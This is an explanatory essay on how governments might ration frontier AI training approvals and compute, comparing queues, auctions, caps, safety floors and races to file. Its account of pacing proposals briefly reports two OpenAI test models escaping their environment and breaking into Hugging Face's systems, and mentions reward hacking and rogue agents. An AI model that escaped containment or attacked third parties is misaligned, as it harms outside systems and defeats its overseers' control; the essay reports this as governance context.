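# Allocating scarce AI compute and training approvals: queues, auctions, tenders and their effect on safety

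## What is scarce in frontier AI and how it can be shared out

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their time, the kind that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell. A developer makes one in a training run, in which tens of thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts text well and, in later stages, carries out tasks well. The developer needs the chips, a data centre to house them and electricity, which at the biggest sites matches the output of a large power station. The term "frontier compute" covers all three.

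More developers want these resources than can have them at once, so some allocation rule determines who goes first and who goes without. Often nobody chose the rule, as when a supplier simply fills orders by date. If governments come to limit large training runs, as some people now propose, they will have to choose a rule deliberately. Their choice will affect safety as well as fairness, because developers adapt to the rule. Approving the earliest filing gives developers a reason to file before they have finished their safety work, while accepting the highest bid favors the richest developer, regardless of how careful it is.

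### What runs short

Spending on chips gives some idea of the demand for AI compute. NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its quarter ending in October 2026. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of that, 110% more than a year before. The company has also promised to buy $390 billion of parts and capacity from its suppliers, up from $279 billion three months earlier, and most of the increase is for multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

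These figures measure demand. A firm that doubles its sales in a year is delivering a great many chips, and its accounts do not show how many orders it delayed. Still, a company would not commit that much money to buying memory years ahead if it expected memory to be easy to find. The hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest cloud data centres, are at the front of the queue, and the same accounts show that they provided $60.1 billion of the data-centre revenue. A developer without its own data centres rents from companies like these, so its access depends on an earlier allocation of chips in which it took no part.

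The supply of power is harder to speed up than the supply of chips. Developers can often build a data centre faster than a utility can build the lines and substations to power it, so large users in Texas queue for grid connections, much as chip buyers queue for Nvidia's chips.

The third scarce input is people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. In the United States, much of this work falls to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (AI Law Wiki, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had such agreements, so at least five developers now bring their models to one office. Outsiders can't tell whether the office is overstretched. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says the administration reportedly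 told it to stop publishing its assessments, and calls for yearly statistics on how many models the government reviews and how long it takes. The evidence for a shortage of evaluators is therefore weaker than the evidence for a shortage of chips. The worry rests mostly on a calculation that a team testing one model at a time, with thirty days for each, would get through about twelve a year.

### Shortages, caps and backlogs

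A shortage of chips or grid connections is physical. Factories and utilities cannot supply everyone today, but they can supply more later, and high prices give them a reason to. An allocation rule for a physical shortage only has to work until supply catches up, and it should avoid slowing the growth in supply.

A cap, by contrast, is a fixed legal limit on the total allowed in a period, which a government could count in training runs, chips or computing operations. The scarcity is deliberate, so investment should not create more room under the cap, and a rule that let developers expand the limit would defeat its purpose.

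Scarcity also arises from backlogs, when officials must review every application but have time for only some. Nobody wants this scarcity, and hiring more reviewers or simplifying reviews would fix it. Meanwhile, poor applications lengthen the backlog because they take at least as long to review as good ones, and often longer. A government that used an auction to deal with its backlog would be charging developers for its own delays.

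A backlog can become a cap. Suppose a law required approval for every large training run but set no limit on the number. If reviewers could handle only twelve applications a year, the limit would be twelve, even though legislators never chose it. Designers of an allocation scheme have to identify which kind of scarcity it addresses, because a remedy for one kind can do harm when applied to another.

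### Permission to train and permission to release

A government can step in before or after a developer trains a model. A training approval is official permission to carry out one large training run. A release approval is permission to sell a finished model or share it with outsiders at all. So far, all such measures in the United States concern release.

The main instrument is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies sixty days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing models with advanced hacking abilities. A developer that takes part gives the government access to its model for up to thirty days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security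 Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. The order does not authorise anyone to require a licence to develop or release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a major developer may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find the danger.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August and kept it from the public. Three people told Axios that the framework exempts open-source models and restricts the developer's own employees from using a new model during the thirty-day review, according to The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). If they are right, a developer under review loses a month of internal use as well as a month of sales, which makes a place near the front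 of the line valuable.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration forced a model off the market without any licensing law. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5, both inside the United States and abroad. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government acted because Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to get information on carrying out a cyberattack, according to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same flaws, but it added safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers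 had Fable 5 back the next day.

Commentators soon said this amounted to licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this version arbitrary, because officials had acted without a formal test or an agreed threshold. In October, Conner (2026) still described the arrangement as a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. The label fits the release of models well enough but not their training, since the directive locked some of Anthropic's staff out of two finished models but did not forbid the company to train another.

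No country is known to limit how many large training runs its developers may start. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, which De Mooy puts at 10^25 operations, but it does not limit the number of such models. China makes providers register chatbots before offering them to the public, which controls release rather than the number of training runs. Rationed training approvals are only a proposal, and there is no direct evidence of how they would work. The indirect evidence comes from how chips and power are allocated, and from other industries where governments have handed out scarce permissions.

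There is a decent argument for requiring approval before training rather than only before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two models in an internal test had escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. One of the two was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. A review before release comes too late to prevent such an accident, but a training approval would come early enough. However, officials could not test a model that did not exist yet, so they would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and how its earlier models behaved.

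### The call to pace the frontier

The Hugging Face break-in also helped bring rationing, previously a specialist's idea, into wider debate. A week or so after OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that progress could then become too fast for anyone to control the results, and that no company or country is in a position to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" the field. OpenAI's chief scientist and several of Anthropic's founders signed. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, conceded in a podcast that the industry may have to slow its pace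 so that society has time to prepare.

The signers wanted tools for slowing AI development but had not agreed on when to use them. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, admitted not knowing what form the tools should take. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan seemed better than panicking in a crisis.

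In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI was now speeding up its own development, and because a more capable group of models that misbehaved as OpenAI's had could do catastrophic damage. Under the plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the access of an employee, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek a global arrangement. The plan does not require training to stop. Amodei also warned that some of the coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because agreements between rivals to hold back can breach competition law.

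Later that month, leaders of six companies joined Trump in signing a White House accord that promised internal controls and outside audits. The accord created no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists the proposals, which include a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model, independent tests with government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. They also include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to build the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait and moved the start of its next large training run from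 November to January, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Critics said the plan did too little. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported much of the outline but doubted that the tests and audits would be strong enough to constrain companies. He noted that companies were already giving their embedded evaluators less than the full access they had promised.

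Amodei's proposals, as written, do not require rationing. A 60-day wait applies to each developer separately, so one company's wait does not lengthen another's. Rationing begins when there is a fixed total, because approving one developer then leaves less room for others. Pacing could quite easily lead to this, though. Compulsory tests create a backlog if there are too few testers. And if governments agreed on an industry-wide limit, which several 2026 proposals would express as a cap on large training runs, they would have to divide it among developers.

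### The rules on offer

Where a cap limits the number of training approvals in a period, each approval is a slot. Most schemes would pair the cap with a safety floor, meaning conditions that every applicant must meet however the slots are handed out. Above the floor, a government has these rules to choose from:

- First-come, first-served gives out slots in order of filing date until none is left. Nobody compares the applicants, so a developer that meets the floor can improve its chances only by filing sooner.
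- A batch window treats all applications that arrive within a set period as filed at the same moment. It takes away the reward for being a day ahead, and it needs a second rule to choose among the applications in the batch.
- A price auction gives the slots to the highest bidders. Safety counts only through the floor.
- A scored tender ranks bids on published criteria, such as safety, as well as price. Much depends on the weight of each criterion and on whether officials can measure it.
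- A tradable permit is a permission that its holder may sell to another developer. Someone still has to decide who holds it first.
- Grandfathering hands out slots free of charge according to past use or existing position. It suits the companies already at the frontier and leaves newcomers to find a way in.
- A lottery picks at random among the applicants who meet the floor. Neither money nor haste improves the odds of a single application, though a developer may try to enter several.
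- Official judgement leaves the choice to an agency or a minister, case by case. Early access to the models under review in the United States seems to work this way: roughly 100 organisations have it, and De Mooy found no published criteria for joining them.

Real schemes mix these methods. An agency might auction most of its slots and assign a few by lottery, or rank the applications received in a set period by score.

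### Four developers and two slots

Applying the rules to one example with invented numbers makes them easier to compare. Four developers, A to D, each want to carry out a large training run, and the government has two slots. Each developer can apply after bare preparation, which is the least work needed to file an application, or after full preparation, which is the safety work it would do without time pressure.

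| Developer | Value of a slot ($bn) | Bare preparation: months | Bare preparation: risk points | Full preparation: months | Full preparation: risk points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| D | 7 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 1 |

A risk point is one percentage point of probability that the run leads to an accident costing society $100 billion, so each point is an expected cost of $1 billion. Slot values are also measured in billions of dollars, so the net benefit of an outcome is the winners' total value minus their total risk points. The example ignores the cost of preparation.

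Suppose A and D get the slots, both after full preparation. Their slots are worth $10 billion + $7 billion = $17 billion and their risk points come to 2 + 1 = 3, so the net benefit is $14 billion, the most any pair can achieve. If the same two developers had hurried, their risk points would have come to 5 + 3 = 8 and the net benefit to $9 billion, so haste would have cost society $5 billion without changing who won. The worst result is for B and C to win after bare preparation, when their slots are worth $15 billion but carry 14 risk points, leaving a net benefit of $1 billion. Any rule that fills both slots will therefore produce a net benefit between $1 billion and $14 billion.

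B's slot is worth almost as much as A's, but B remains the riskiest of the four even after nine months of work. C is quick and has the least to gain. D is the safest but takes the longest to prepare even a bare application. Under a rule based only on value, A and B get the slots, while under one that also subtracts the risk after full preparation, A and D do.

The example simplifies reality in three ways. It counts a slot's full value to the developer as a gain to society, although some of that value may come from business taken from rivals. It assumes that the two losing developers train nothing, at home or abroad. It also gives the probability of an AI accident to the nearest percentage point, which is more precise than anyone can estimate.

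The $100 billion figure is also a guess, though a plausible one, since Amodei put the possible damage from a group of rogue AI agents taking over the internet at hundreds of billions. A higher figure raises the expected cost of each point of risk. At $200 billion, giving B the slot would have an expected cost of $10 billion even after full preparation. That exceeds the slot's $9 billion value, so the government would do better to leave it empty.

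## Deciding what to ration and what safety to require of everyone

A government worried about large training runs can set a safety test and approve every developer that passes, without limiting the number of runs. The US Federal Aviation Administration already regulates aircraft designs this way. It has no quota and certifies any design whose maker can show that it meets the requirements.

*Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the aviation certification process to AI. A developer would need a "Training Authorization" before starting a run above some large number of operations. While the model trained under monitoring, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. The paper cites American commercial aviation, which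 had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, as evidence that the method works. That count excludes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people abroad in a type of aircraft American regulators had certified.

If the government doesn't limit the number of approvals, nobody gains by filing first or bidding high, so it needs no allocation rule. The number of approvals also depends on how many projects are safe. Under a cap of two, officials must turn away a third developer, however careful it is, and may be tempted to fill an empty slot with an applicant they would otherwise refuse.

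In the four-developer example, capping the number of developers at two reduces the net benefit by $8 billion. If all four train after full preparation, their runs are worth $32 billion and carry 10 risk points, for a net benefit of $22 billion. The best pair achieves $14 billion, because the cap shuts out B and C, which would each have added more value than risk. If the cost of an accident rises to $200 billion, the risk of B's run outweighs its value, but a test can exclude B and still allow the other three to train. Their net benefit would be $13 billion, compared with $11 billion for the best pair.

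### The case for a cap

That arithmetic depends on two doubtful assumptions: that officials can measure the risk of each run, and that one run does not make another more dangerous.

Even small risks add up across developers. In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, suggest that one possible rule is for each company to keep its existential risk (roughly, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control) below 1% a month. If five companies each ran at that limit and their risks were independent, the chance of disaster would be almost 5% in a month and about 45% in a year. Regulators could tighten the limit as more companies joined, but nobody can reliably tell a monthly risk of 1% from one of 0.2%. Capping the number of training runs is a much cruder way to limit total risk, but officials can count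 runs.

A cap on approvals also limits the harm from a poor test. If one approval in twenty is a mistake, reducing approvals from sixty to twenty reduces the number of mistakes from about three to about one.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, separates slowing AI down from making it meet safety standards, and notes that a person can want either without the other. He worries that AI is improving faster than people can respond. Security teams may still be fixing the flaws one model exposed when a free model of similar ability appears, and Congress may take longer to pass a bill than developers take to produce a new generation of models. A safety test does not help with this if every model passes and they all arrive within a few months.

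In the example, admitting B and C adds $8 billion. The cap is therefore worth having if allowing four runs at once instead of two creates more than 8 risk points beyond those the developers create individually. The actual threshold is probably lower, because a slot is worth less to a developer when three rivals also have new models than when only one does.

A cap on training runs may not slow the field very much. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns of a "software overhang", in which a developer's researchers keep improving their methods while it waits for approval, so the eventual run produces a larger jump in capability. Foreign rivals may steal the unused methods in the meantime. A cap is therefore better at limiting the number of big steps the industry takes each year than at limiting their size.

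For most governments, requiring a safety test is a better starting point than capping the number of training runs. A cap needs a further reason, such as a danger that grows with the number of runs or serious doubt about the test.

### Slots and operations

A cap needs a unit, and developers will economise on whatever the government counts.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier runs, once or twice a year each, with each run tying up much of a company's computing power for months. Slots for so few runs should be easy to count, but a developer with one slot has a strong incentive to make its run as large as possible and to keep adding training to an approved model instead of starting a new one. It will also keep its other runs just small enough not to need a slot. Officials must therefore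 define a large run, usually by the number of operations, the individual arithmetic steps that the chips perform.

Casper (2025) explains that regulators like this measure because the number of operations correlates with capability and risk, officials can learn it early, and outsiders can verify it. But it is hard to decide which operations to count. A developer might use many operations on failed attempts, or use a large model to write the training data for a small one. Counting only the final run would understate the compute used to produce the small model.

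The bigger problem is that training a model of a given ability takes fewer operations over time. According to Belfield, 10^26 operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024, and governments meant to raise it over time. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Another Anthropic founder wrote that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many had used far less, in a post quoted in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). A law requiring a slot for each run above 10^26 operations would not have covered most of Anthropic's models that year. To keep covering models of a given ability, governments would have had to lower the threshold.

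Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability, and then assumed that

C = k log F + b,

where C is a model's capability, F the number of operations in its training and b the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each with one training recipe at several sizes, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The number of operations needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

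At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. After two years under a fixed cap, a developer could build what would have taken 36 times the permitted operations when the cap began. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone added about 0.3 points of capability a year, while the frontier as a whole advanced by 0.55. A cap that froze the size of training runs would therefore have left more than half of the progress in place.

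The estimate of six is very uncertain. Depending on which Llama family supplies k, the yearly factor ranges from 1, where the cap does not loosen at all, to 50, where it would be almost useless within a year. A different way of choosing the frontier models gave a central figure of nine. The data also end in 2025. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a staff member at METR, which evaluates frontier models, who attributed much of the recent acceleration in AI research to more efficient use of compute. If that is right, six may be too low for 2026.

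A government could lower the cap on a schedule, but it would have to guess how fast efficiency will improve. If the law cut the cap to a sixth of its previous level each year and efficiency only tripled, the effective limit would halve every year. Developers could then reasonably complain that Congress was gradually banning their work.

### Counting capability instead

Some people would limit what models can do instead of how many computing operations they use. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* using pretraining loss to set such limits. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* explains that developers would agree not to cross certain limits until their ability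 to monitor AI behaviour had reached some milestone. Every developer that reached the milestone could go on, so this is a test rather than a quota.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of limiting loss but objected that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns tasks such as coding or problem solving by being rewarded for success. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports some of his comparisons. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first. It would also encourage developers to use more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to cheat.

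A broad index of capability would catch o3, but only after its developer had trained it, and officials cannot ration in advance something they can measure only afterwards. Capability therefore works better as a trigger for pausing a model's development to check it than as a unit for quotas.

### Chips, shares and reviewers' time

Chips are physical, and few companies own large numbers of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of compute and its allocation among the things inspectors can verify now or soon. Belfield proposes a register of advanced chips backed by random inspections, and describes a scheme in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not answer in time, it may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns this without seeing the work itself.

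However, a limit on chips owned would fall hardest on companies with many customers, since answering their requests takes chips too. Developers would replace old chips with faster ones or rent from cloud companies, perhaps abroad, so the limit would have to cover rented chips and convert every model of chip into a common unit. It would still loosen as methods improved, just as a cap on operations does.

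Officials could limit the share of a company's compute that goes to a given purpose. Anthropic has shown that a company can measure such shares. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6% of the compute Anthropic used for research and development in one week of July 2026 went to safety work. The figure was 12% for research done by AI agents. But Anthropic decided for itself what counted as safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about the company's 14-day wait before using a new model in research, because safety work is exempt and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Shares also don't show growth in total compute, so a company limited to 15% could double the chips it uses for that purpose by doubling its stock.

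The last candidate for rationing is a place in the review queue. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the US testing office, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's strength would depend on the office's staffing. Developers would also have a reason to submit long, awkward applications when reviewers were busiest. If approval were compulsory, the queue would unintentionally cap the number of releases, so officials are better off treating it as a backlog to clear.

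### Limits that bind each company separately

A share differs from the other units in one useful way. When a government limits each company to a percentage of its own compute, there is no common total to fight over. The AI Futures Project built its main domestic proposals on limits of this sort. Lifland and colleagues set out four options in August 2026:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models. A simple way to enforce this is to make them use all their compute to serve outside customers.
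- Companies devote at least 70% of their compute, for example, to outside customers and at least 25% to safety work, publishing nearly all the code and results of that work.
- Companies use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- Outside assessors estimate each company's risk, and the government holds it below a maximum, such as the 1% a month mentioned above.

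The group would start with the pause, which is easiest to enforce, then adopt either the minimum shares or the nine-month lag, and work towards the risk limit, which it considers best but hardest to run well. If both minimum shares refer to a company's total compute, they would be a severe limit, leaving just 5% for everything else, including training the next model. The publication rule is clever, though, because auditors need not decide whether a project is really about safety. A company that passed off valuable capability research as safety work would have to publish it, giving it to its rivals.

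Any such limit depends on knowing what a company's chips are doing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose audited compute disclosures. A company would log who ran each job on its chips, on which kind of chip and for how long. It would then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it helped to make AI more capable, and weight the hours by chip quality. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them.

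Larsen and Dean use the example of a company that starts with 64% of its compute on capability research, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and doubt that a year would be enough to prevent disaster.

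Lifland argues that most other limits need the same disclosures. A company could obey a ban on unapproved training in the data centres that auditors visit and break it in one they do not know about. It could just as easily use hidden chips to evade a rule that only older models may do research. This seems right, and it also applies to a cap on slots, which is harder to enforce than it looks. However, Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capability research precisely, and Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game.

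None of the four options makes developers compete for permission, and neither do the waiting periods that Amodei proposed. The group's international proposal, Plan A, differs because it would sell permits.

The drawback is that the government gives up control of total research compute. The amount allowed rises whenever a new company enters or an existing one buys more chips. An equal percentage also preserves the companies' present ranking, since 15% of a very large stock of chips is much more than 15% of a small one. The rule also treats careful and careless companies alike unless regulators add separate safety conditions.

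### The safety floor

Those conditions form the safety floor, which a government can set with or without a cap. OpenAI is among those that want a national floor. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, it asks Congress to build on laws in California, New York and Illinois with common requirements that include evaluating severe risks, but it does not propose a quota.

Drawing on *Certified Safe* and Belfield, an application for a training approval could contain:

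- a description of the planned model, a timetable, and a forecast of what the model will be able to do at each stage of training;
- a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the run is acceptably safe (operators of nuclear power plants have to make one);
- proof of security against theft, perhaps measured on the five-level scale of RAND, a research institute, whose third level is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees (no AI company had reached it by September 2024, Belfield wrote);
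- plans for testing the model during training, with results that would make the developer stop.

Only the developer's record with earlier models would describe events rather than intentions. The capability forecast is the weakest part of the file, because new abilities can appear abruptly as models grow. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes estimating capability at checkpoints during the training run. An approval could expire at any checkpoint where the model's capability exceeded the forecast.

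*Certified Safe* also points out that nobody has a complete list of requirements that would make a model safe, and that many of the experiments needed to show a model meets them do not exist. Until those experiments exist, a safety floor will mostly test whether a developer has prepared seriously. That is still useful, because a badly chosen allocation rule tends to make developers rush their preparation.

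If officials could measure risk exactly and each of the four developers could choose only bare or full preparation, a safety floor would narrow the range of possible results from allocating two slots.

| Highest risk allowed per run | Who can pass | Worst result from two winners ($bn) | Best result ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | All four, even after bare preparation | 1 | 14 |
| 5 points | A and D after either preparation; B and C only after full preparation | 8 | 14 |
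| 2 points | A, C and D, only after full preparation | 10 | 14 |

A floor of 5 points removes the worst outcomes before officials choose an allocation rule, but A and D can still rush because they pass with bare preparation. At 2 points, all the remaining candidates prepare fully, but there are three of them for two slots, so officials still need another way to choose between them. Tightening the floor to 1 point would leave only D, with one slot empty and a net benefit of $6 billion.

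The government should therefore set the safety floor separately from the allocation rule. The floor limits the danger the government will accept from any developer, and neither a high bid nor an early filing date should exempt anyone from it. The allocation rule determines which of the applicants that meet the floor get a slot. Officials with eight applicants and two slots may be tempted to raise the floor until only two pass. They would then be choosing winners while claiming to test for safety, and developers would learn that the published standard was not the one officials applied.

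A demanding minimum safety standard can also protect large companies, which can more easily afford the paperwork. Belfield expects compliance to cost a small fraction of what a frontier run costs. Fist, Khan and colleagues are more worried about regulation in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They would reject any measure that systematically handicaps cautious developers or that officials could easily misuse to concentrate power in a few companies.

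### Developers outside the scheme

So far the example has assumed that developers without a slot train nothing, but under a national cap they might train in a country with no cap and no floor. Suppose A and D train at home after full preparation, while B and C train abroad after bare preparation. The total risk is 3 + 14 = 17 points, compared with 10 if there were no cap and a floor made everyone prepare fully. If an accident abroad does as much damage as one at home, a cap that developers can avoid by moving abroad can be more dangerous than no cap.

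Controlling chips offers some protection. Belfield proposes letting companies gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight, and letting countries import them only if they regulate frontier AI to an agreed standard. This works while a few friendly countries dominate the supply, but it does less to restrain a rival government that makes its own chips or smuggles them in.

In 2026 most of the argument was about China. The common objection to an American cap is that Chinese developers would keep their pace and take the lead. Anthropic made a related case that year for tighter export controls, warning that Chinese companies could catch up if the United States failed to protect its advantage in compute. If compute determines who leads, that is a reason to hesitate before limiting how American companies use theirs. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25%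 of its research and development* that President Trump rejected any new rules after Amodei's September essay and called fears about AI "a hoax".

Supporters of pacing reply that Chinese developers depend on American progress, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down. Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation, and also benefit from published research, cheaper data and theft. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models trail the American frontier by about seven months, or perhaps nine after allowing for models that American companies keep to themselves. It estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months without help from American advances.

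ChinaTalk also points out that each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute, so giving up a large share of compute loses less ground than one might expect. The figures from Ho and colleagues support this. Cutting a training run to a quarter of its size would lower the model's capability by about 0.23 points, or five months of progress at the rate they measured. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute would use up much of the American lead but not all of it, while longer safety testing before release would roughly preserve the lead.

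Larsen and Dean expect their 15% cap to delay American developers by one year, which is longer than an American lead of seven to nine months. The United States would stay ahead only if Chinese developers also slowed down considerably. How much they would slow depends on how much they still copy American models, which American companies are trying to prevent. Anthropic says that early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress will depend less on American progress, so each month of American delay will shorten the lead by closer to a full month.

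## When first-come, first-served creates a race to file

If more developers meet the safety floor than there are slots, the easiest rule for officials is to approve them in order of filing date. The rule costs almost nothing to run, and most people accept a queue as fair. It also tempts developers to cut their safety work short to file sooner. How tempted they are depends on what a slot is worth and who pays for an accident.

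### Two developers and one slot

Suppose two identical developers want one slot, which is worth V to either of them. A run causes an accident with probability r_b after bare preparation and with a lower probability, r_f, after full preparation. A developer that causes an accident loses L, which may be much less than society loses. The developer that doesn't get the slot has a payoff of zero.

If both developers prepare fully, they file at the same time and each has an even chance of the slot, so each can expect (V − r_f L)/2. A developer that files bare against a careful rival wins for certain and can expect V − r_b L. Haste therefore pays when

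V − r_b L > (V − r_f L)/2,

which simplifies to

V > (2r_b − r_f)L.

Take a slot worth $10 billion, risks of 5% and 2%, and an accident that costs the developer $50 billion. The right-hand side is then $4 billion, well below the value of the slot. One developer's expected gain, in billions of dollars, depends on both choices:

| | Rival prepares fully | Rival files bare |
|---|---|---|
| Developer prepares fully | 4.5 | 0 |
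| Developer files bare | 7.5 | 3.75 |

Each developer does better by filing bare, whatever its rival does, so both file bare and get $3.75 billion each instead of the $4.5 billion each could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each developer still has an even chance of winning, but the risk of an accident has risen from 2% to 5%.

The race costs each developer only $0.75 billion, which may not be enough to make it lobby for a different rule. If an accident costs society $100 billion, as in the four-developer example, the race raises the expected damage by $3 billion, and people outside the two companies bear half of that.

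A developer with no rival would never file without doing its safety work first. It would get the slot whenever it applied, so hurrying would only increase its own expected accident costs.

### Making accidents more expensive

In this example, raising L, for instance by making developers pay for more of the damage they cause, makes full preparation the best reply to a careful rival only when L exceeds $125 billion. A developer that had to pay the full $100 billion would still hurry, because against a careful rival it could expect $5 billion from filing bare and only $4 billion from preparing fully. Full liability makes a developer account for the harm to the public but not the harm to the rival whose slot it takes.

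Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, reach a similar conclusion about releasing AI products. In their model, two firms can each release a possibly unsafe system immediately or test it before release. The right level of liability aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, but each firm still has an incentive to release first, which weakens only if the first-mover advantage shrinks.

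If an accident would cost between $125 billion and $200 billion, the outcome depends on what the developers expect of each other. At $150 billion, two careful developers can expect $3.5 billion each, and either would drop to $2.5 billion by hurrying. But a developer that expects its rival to hurry can expect $1.25 billion if it hurries too and nothing if it is careful. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to be careful or for both to hurry, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its choice alone. Choi and colleagues find the same kind of trap in their model and attribute it to "fear of missing out". Above $200 billion, neither developer hurries, because the expected cost of an accident is more than the slot is worth.

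The much richer model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) has the same three ranges. Two firms can speed up or slow down at any time while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium, and the leader can do better by slowing down. In between, either racing or restraint can last.

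Restraint is possible in that middle range because each firm can see when the other speeds up and can respond. Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain the longer firms can hide their progress. A queue for a single slot is an extreme version of this problem, since a developer may not learn that its rival has filed until the slot is gone.

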